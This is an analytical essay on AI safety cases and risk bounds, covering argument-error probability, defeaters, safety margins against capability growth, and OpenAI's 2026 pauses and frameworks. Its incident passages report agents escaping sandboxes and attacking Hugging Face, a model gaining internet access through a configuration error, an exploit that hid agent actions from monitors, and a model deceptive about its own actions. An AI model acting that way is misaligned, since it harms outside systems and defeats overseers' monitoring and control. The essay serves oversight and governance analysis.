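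OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors used in its investigation. Even if the estimate is accurate, it shows only that monitoring can limit how long agents act undetected. That limit prevents serious damage if staff respond and the agents need more than a day to cause it. Some agents may need less time, since Mythos 5's software reached 15 systems in about an hour.

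In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This reduces how often the hazard occurs, but it does not limit the damage when an agent does break out. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and one agent with a working method could have shared it with the others.

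Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their doubt is justified for controls that an agent can probe and defeat. It applies much less to a test network with no outside connection, though people still have to set that network up correctly, as Anthropic's case shows.

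Complete isolation can also weaken the evidence for the safety case's capability forecast. Some tests are more realistic with internet access, so a developer that removes every connection may protect outsiders from the test but learn less about what the model could do once released. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its danger.

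## What if the limit on damage was wrongly calculated?

If the argument for a limit contains a mistake, the true worst case may be far larger than the safety case states. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for this. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

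*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance that an incident does more damage than its stated limit. Reviewers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of a breach if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw, much as 1 percent of doubt dominated the result in conservative Bayesian inference. If the developer improved its system until the calculated chance was one in ten million, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to about 6.

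### Why frequency matters again

A sound consequence bound holds however often incidents happen, but a flawed one may not. The table gives the chance of at least one breach in a year, in millionths, assuming that the figures above apply to each incident and that any flaw lasts all year.

| Incidents a year | If the argument is sound | Added by the possible flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
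| 10 | 10 | 96 | 106 |
| 100 | 100 | 634 | 734 |

Revising the forecast from one incident a year to 100 makes the estimated probability of a breach about 67 times as high. The flaw can add at most 1,000 in a million to that probability, because the argument is flawed in only 1 case out of 1,000.

Frequent incidents also test the argument. After 100 incidents without a breach, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,700. Ord and colleagues recommend checking models this way, by comparing their predictions about small, common events with what happens. This check works only if a flaw would show up in small events too.

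### How often are arguments flawed?

One in a thousand is probably not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors.

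An argument can fail in its theory (the general science), its model (how the analyst applies the theory to the case) or its calculations. A long argument can fail at many points. A 1999 study of whether a particle collider might turn the Earth into "strange matter" took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

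Physicists found a flaw in the collider's safety assessment after the machine had been running for five years. The assessment relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe it. The corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. The formula needs *P*(*X*|not *A*) as well as the chance of a flaw because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

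*P*(*X*|not *A*) is also the hardest number to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. In the developer's example, raising it from 1 percent to 10 percent raises the total from 11 to 101 in a million, and lowering it to 0.1 percent gives 2. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing incredible claims than for producing precise ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that it would cause a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

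When an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, doubt about the argument should usually raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For moderate risks, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. A developer can't use this reply for a system it already knows could cause serious harm.

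### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues report a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons, while Brookings, an American research institute, reports 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly twice the highest prediction.

The designers expected lithium-6, about 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, to drive the reaction, and left the rest, lithium-7, out of their model. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and the tritium released enormous energy when it fused. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. The debris contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one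 of whom died.

The designers knew what was in the fuel and understood the relevant nuclear theory, but they wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. They could not have detected this mistake from the predicted range, because it accounted only for uncertainty about the reactions in their model, and they had left some reactions out.

Every model leaves things out. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should search for the simplifications in a safety case and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. If the bomb's designers had done this, they would have listed their treatment of lithium-7 as a simplification, though they might still have judged it harmless.

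### Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had much more warning. It originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, water rose to roughly 14 or 15 metres above sea level around the main reactor buildings, which stood on ground 10 metres high.

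In 2002 a Japanese government research body concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to its Fukushima plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the 15.7-metre estimate and asked a civil engineering society to study it before they built any new defences.

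The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant assumed that recorded earthquakes near the site showed how large a future one could be. Seismologists had also expected sections of the offshore fault to break separately, but in 2011 several broke together. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had overlooked a reaction, whereas TEPCO, the plant's operator, had a nearly correct estimate of the tsunami's height three years before the accident and hadn't decided whether to believe it.

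### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. The 15.7-metre calculation was one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. The examples in the table challenge the earlier claim that no incident with the purchasing agent can cost more than $80,000.

| Type | What it challenges | Example |
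|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Invoices show that one incident cost $120,000 |
| Undermining | The evidence | The bank tested its spending limit on a different kind of account |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The limit works, but the agent can also sign contracts |

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for assessing safety cases, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is built around defeaters. The developer first makes the positive case, with as few gaps in the logic as possible. Reviewers then look for defeaters, and the developer has to refute each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, the developer lists the doubts that remain and decides whether the risk from them is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that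 depends on that claim.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines a safety case for which DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not say how large the remaining risks were. The reviewers concluded that nobody could assess how much confidence the case deserved while those defeaters were unresolved.

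A simple way to measure confidence in a safety case is to count the defeaters that have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of ten defeaters. The count gives every defeater equal weight, so a nuclear operator could score 9|10 even if the unresolved defeater were the risk of a tsunami.

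### Why credible numbers are hard to obtain

The argument-error formula requires a probability that the argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this probability for a consequence bound that forms a small, hypothetical part of a cyber safety case. The developer claims that a new kind of AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage, because the developer would take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The $1 billion comes from the claim that no previous attack of a new kind did more damage in the seven days after detection. TEPCO relied on the historical record in much the same way.

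The seven-day claim has seven components, one of which is that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. If the components are independent, the developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each to have 95 percent confidence in the whole claim, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Multiplying lower confidence levels, chosen for illustration, gave 20 percent for the whole claim, and a more conservative method gave zero.

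Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3 percent. Some components are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. The components are also not fully independent, because the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. A more thorough argument can also score lower, because each extra step with any doubt attached lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

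Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini stand in for human experts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The resulting estimate was a 67 percent chance that developers' incentives discourage shutdowns, and repeated runs gave similar results. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

Even 95 percent confidence in the calculated limit would be far too low for a catastrophic risk. If the calculation has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 percent chance of damage exceeding the limit, the overall chance of exceeding it is about 500 in a million.

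### Do developers claim too much confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, criticizes how developers treat this uncertainty. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that no framework specified how much risk the company would accept after all precautions, or described a process for estimating probabilities.

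They also object that the frameworks don't allow enough for tests that miss a dangerous capability. Companies often treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least. The frameworks also plan mainly for foreseen routes to harm. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had left out no threat with substantial risk, yet set aside highly persuasive AI because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of total risk that includes unforeseen routes, even if that part is a guess, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2 percent chance.

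They consider the objection that critics would dispute any number a company published, and answer that allowing such disputes is largely the purpose of publishing one. A stronger objection is that credible numbers are hard to obtain. If nobody can defend 99.3 percent for one component of a small argument, a published total may mostly reflect who chose the inputs, and companies have an interest in a low total. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold for a similar reason.

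This reply is a good reason not to let a number settle the decision, but it doesn't justify ignoring the chance that the limit is wrong. A developer that treats its limit as certain has in effect set that chance at zero. Developers could instead work backwards from the total risk they claim. If a flawed argument would lead to a breach 1 percent of the time, a developer that claims a total risk below one in a million must believe that fewer than one in 10,000 arguments like its own are flawed. Reviewers can judge whether that is believable without agreeing on an exact figure.

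### Do independent limits help?

A second limit on damage helps a great deal if it can hold even when the argument for the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and we would already know from natural cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If that was wrong too, the observed lifespans of dense stars implied that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

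If two limits each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed one time in a million. But suppose half of each limit's chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they share. Both are then flawed about one time in 2,000, so adding the second limit only halves the risk.

The difference between independent and shared failures matters more as the number of protections grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide. They also compared seven real techniques for making AI systems behave safely and tentatively found that many of the ways they could fail are shared, such as a sudden jump in capability. Their analysis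 is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together.

Fukushima Daiichi had several emergency generators so that one breakdown would not cut the power. But they all depended on the buildings staying dry, and the flood damaged the generators or the equipment that carried their power, leaving only one able to supply electricity. The purchasing agent has a similar weakness. Its daily spending limit and expiring permission work only if it spends through its own account, so it could get around both by obtaining an employee's payment card. A cap on all the company's bank payments would still apply.

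Reviewers can find shared assumptions by checking which limits each defeater would defeat. An upward revision of capability may defeat several at once. For example, a sandbox and a monitor both depend on the agent being unable to get around them, and both failed against OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Repeating a calculation can catch errors of arithmetic, but not errors in the model behind it. A second team using the same model of Castle Bravo would also have predicted about 6 megatons. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers in effect did the job of the team arguing for the danger, but nobody had to respond to their calculation before the plant could keep running.

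## How are safety cases kept valid while forecasts change?

Developers keep a safety case valid by re-examining it before its safety margin runs out, and by strengthening safeguards or restricting use when the argument no longer holds. How often they need to re-examine it depends on how fast risk is growing and how long they take to respond.

### How long a margin lasts

If the estimated risk starts at *R* and doubles every *d* months, it is *R* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* months. With a safety margin of *m*, the risk reaches the threshold after

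*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) months

The table gives the result in months.

| Safety margin | Risk doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 27 | 16 | 13 |
| 100 | 53 | 31 | 27 |

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If risk had grown at the same rate as task length, a developer relying on the November estimate would have expected a fourfold safety margin to last 16 months, but it would have lasted just over nine. A hundredfold margin with a doubling time of four months lasts only as long as a tenfold margin with a doubling time of eight.

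The developer has to review the case and respond within this time. Suppose it reviews the case every *v* months and needs *s* months to act on what it finds, while risk doubles every *d* months. A problem that arises just after one review may go unnoticed until the next, so the margin at each review has to be more than 2<sup>(*v* + *s*)/*d*</sup>. With a review every six months and one month to respond, as Clymer and colleagues allowed in their misuse example, the minimum margin is 1.8 if risk doubles every eight months, 2.8 if it doubles every 4.7 months and 3.4 if it doubles every four months.

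Risk can grow faster than any of the forecast quantities behind it. If attackers' chance of success doubles every six months and the number of attempts doubles every twelve months, risk doubles every four months.

The formula also overestimates how long the margin lasts when the threshold applies to uplift. In the earlier example, expected harm was $60 million a year with the AI and $40 million without it, so the uplift was $20 million against a threshold of $50 million. That margin of 2.5 should last almost 11 months if risk doubles every eight months. But if only the risk with the AI is growing, it reaches $90 million in less than five months, and the uplift then reaches the threshold.

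Risk also need not grow at the same rate as capability. Nobody has shown that attackers do twice as much harm when models can complete tasks twice as long. Harm may grow faster, for example when all five steps of an attack must succeed, or more slowly if defenders use the same models. Test scores are an even worse guide to growth because they cannot exceed 100 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models went from 27 to 76 percent on a set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025. If the score had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have passed 100 percent within another month. The developer therefore has to justify *d* separately for risk, and should try several values.

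### Revising part of a safety case

In traditional engineering, a safety case changes little between design changes or certifications. Lee and colleagues build on an earlier proposal for "dynamic" safety cases, in which developers link claims to live measurements and update the argument as results arrive. They describe software that would automatically add new test and monitoring results to the case, a second tool that government bodies or accredited reviewers would use to check the case, and a registry that would store each approved version.

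The developer in the earlier misuse example could attach an indicator to each of its three forecasts and set a trigger for each, a value at which it must revise that part of the case. Each trigger has to be lower than the value at which the case fails, because the developer needs time to respond. If each quantity could double every four months and a response takes two months, the trigger should be about 71 percent of the failure value.

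| Forecast | Possible indicator | Case fails at | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 attempts a year | Accounts banned for serious attempts | 100 | 71 |
| 0.15% chance of success with the AI | Laboratory trials and capability tests | 0.225% | 0.16% |
| $1 billion of damage per success | Losses in comparable attacks | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion |

The trigger for the success rate is barely above the current forecast, so almost any evidence of greater capability should prompt a revision. The developer also has to recalculate the total, because the case can fail before any indicator reaches its trigger. For example, with 70 attempts, a success rate of 0.155 percent and $1.75 billion of damage per success, every indicator is still below its trigger, but the uplift is about $67 million, which is enough for the case to fail.

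Partial revision works well when only the number of attempts has changed, but a jump in capability can change several forecasts at once and leave little of the case to reuse. Dynamic safety cases are therefore hardest to maintain when they are most needed. The indicators can also be slow. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes eight weeks, and a developer may learn about a new jailbreak only after people have used it.

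Automatic updates could also leave executives with a current document that they don't understand. In their work on understanding in safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues warn that pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when no human understands them. They propose that the decision-maker write a short argument that she understands the case well enough, including what she has not grasped. She would have to show that she can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. An examiner could ask her what would happen to the conclusion if the number of attackers doubled. The researchers devised such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

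Their trial case concerns a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its robots. They raise three timing challenges to the company's claim about taking the agent down: the time between detection and response, capability growth within the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. The second challenge means that a claim can be true when the company makes it and become false before it expires. If the company shows in January that its reviewers catch the agent's sabotage, and the claim runs until July, it must also show that they could catch sabotage by the agent as it will be in July. The third challenge limits what any update can achieve, because withdrawing the agent does not remove a hidden flaw from robots that customers are already using.

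### OpenAI's rules for updating

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which supports the EU's AI Act. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI compares the model with a series of capability tiers and allows for "appropriate safety margins". It doesn't say how large these margins are, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long they will last. Its only example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model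 can do in real use. This partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues that companies treat test results as an upper limit.

OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are serious incidents, new uses that increase risk, and further training that changes the model's capabilities. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

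For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. A risk that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a model with a smaller margin than that could cross its threshold between decisions. The duty to update on new evidence is supposed to cover such cases, but it depends on someone at the company noticing the evidence and judging it serious enough to require an update.

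OpenAI will skip the six-monthly update in any of three situations, and each leaves a gap:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed. The number of attackers may still have doubled, or users may have found better ways to prompt the same model.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The older one may stay on the market, and the release may be late.
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. That comparison helps only if the justification for the model on the other side of it still holds.

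The company reviews the whole framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of changes in capability, safeguards and law. If risk doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold between reviews held 12 months apart.

A developer can also restore a safety case by changing the threshold. For example, Anthropic redefined its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and made the capability test harder to meet. There can be good reasons for such a change, but reviewers should assess the model against both definitions so they can tell whether the safety case holds because the model is safer or because the definition changed.

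### From High to Critical

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability model as one that could open unprecedented routes. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

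The High and Critical levels, like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, roughly separate frequency from severity. A move from High to Critical should therefore prompt a developer to reconsider any limit on damage, as well as the number of attacks it expects.

After its models' hacking scores jumped in late 2025, OpenAI warned that coming models might reach the High level in cybersecurity. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests of the next model, Astra, showed large advances in programming and hacking over a few days in early August. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems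 without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. It also said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy test suggests the caution was reasonable.

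The announcement raised OpenAI's estimate of capability, but the company did not publish new estimates of the frequency of attacks or the worst case. For a safety case based on expected harm, someone would still have to work out how the new rating affected each estimate.

### What the pauses changed

OpenAI paused work on its models several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered, so the company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

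After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

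OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

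In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and too ready to act without permission.

These decisions affected different parts of a safety case.

| Step | What it changed |
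|---|---|
| Treating Astra as possibly Critical | The capability estimate, with no published change to the frequency of attacks |
| Pausing training or internal use | Access, while the pause lasted |
| Cutting training off from the internet | What an agent can reach, and so a limit on damage |
| Faster alerts and shutdowns | How long an agent can act, if monitors notice it |
| More alignment training | How often models attempt harmful actions |
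| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Access only |

A pause adds little to a safety margin by itself. If risk doubles every 4.7 months, two weeks of growth increases risk by about 7 percent. A pause is more useful for the work it allows, such as finding and closing routes to the internet. One company's pause also cannot reduce the risk from models already on the market or from its competitors' models.

The time limit is weaker than the shutdown speed suggests. OpenAI built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports. But under the August rules, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up something worrying, and staff have a further 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore have about an hour to act, which was long enough for Claude Mythos 5's malicious software to spread.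 The limit also depends on monitoring detecting the agent's behaviour. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed that in a pilot review they had found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The internet restriction is more useful for a consequence bound. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says frontier training should take place without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. The company isolates each model in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine, cuts off the whole computing cluster, and then has its strongest models try to escape. It needs to keep repeating these attempts as capability rises.

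### Safety cases before training continues

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines would require a safety case for frontier reinforcement learning, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. A separate team member would write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The article adds that OpenAI was putting the measures into practice internally.

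Two of the rules deal with change. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately. The second rule is the kind of trigger that dynamic safety cases rely on, but it suits sudden discoveries better than gradual revisions. If a capability estimate rises by a tenth each month, no single increase clearly invalidates the case, so OpenAI would need a numerical limit to know when to stop.

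The guidelines also include measures to keep the evidence reliable. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI proposes to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to block a run when this recognition exceeds a set level. It would also store agents' records where nobody can alter them. Without such measures, a model could behave well only during tests, and a developer might lower its forecast because of misleading evidence.

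By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Each model can therefore be re-examined at least twice, but the timing depends on the company's release schedule, not on the growth of outside threats. thezvi thought the September proposal might not be enough but would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

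Outsiders will check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards alongside its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working covertly against the company.
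- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 1.8-fold during a four-month assessment, so Apollo's findings may also describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

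### Limits tied to capability

Developers can also schedule reviews by capability instead of by date. OpenAI's leaders proposed this in late 2026, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 1 December 2026). Companies would agree on a series of capability limits. Before a model exceeded one, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Companies could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew.

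With this approach, nobody has to forecast when a model will reach the next limit. If progress doubles in speed, the review comes sooner. A wrong guess about *d* would not invalidate a safety case written for models below the limit, although the case could still fail if more people tried to misuse the model.

The proposal depends on measuring capability well. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning attacks while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published values for its models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI has also found that models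 get harder to monitor as capability rises, and for the first limit it wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That seems a better basis for a safety case, since a loss of monitoring directly undermines claims about detection and response.

The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### Acting early on weak evidence

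When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, it knew only that it could not rule out Critical capability. Whether it makes sense to act on evidence like this depends on the cost of acting, *c*, the harm that action would prevent if the danger is real, *H*, and the probability that it is real, *p*. Leaving aside everything else, a pause is worthwhile if

*p* > *c*/*H*

Suppose a two-week pause costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the warning is right. The developer should pause if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 5 percent. At exactly 5 percent, 19 out of 20 such pauses would turn out unnecessary. A record of false alarms therefore doesn't show that the developer was wrong to act.

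False alarms have drawbacks that this sum can leave out. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and estimated that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors. Delaying a model that is good at hacking also delays the defenders who could use it to find and repair flaws. And if most alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously, a concern Clymer and colleagues raised about overly conservative tests.

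Competition further raises the cost of pausing. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the September delay but described the leading companies as locked in a race. OpenAI complains that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said its decision was independent of any safety incidents. If a competitor carries on, the company that pauses bears the whole cost and prevents only part of the harm, so *c* rises and *H* falls. Shared standards would reduce both effects.

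Developers can also make a pause less disruptive by stopping only the activities that the evidence concerns. OpenAI let some Astra work continue under stricter controls and moved safety research to the new environments before other work. A partial pause is worthwhile at a lower probability of danger than a complete one, provided that the developer knows which activities are dangerous. A broad pause was easier to justify in July, before OpenAI knew this.

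At $50 million for every two weeks, a six-month pause would cost $650 million, and the developer would need to be 65 percent sure of the danger to justify committing to all six months in advance. It makes more sense to begin with two weeks and use them to collect better evidence. The developer should also decide at the start what evidence would allow it to resume. Toner notes that there is no settled science for showing that advanced AI is safe, so a company under commercial pressure may otherwise accept whatever evidence it has when the two weeks are over.
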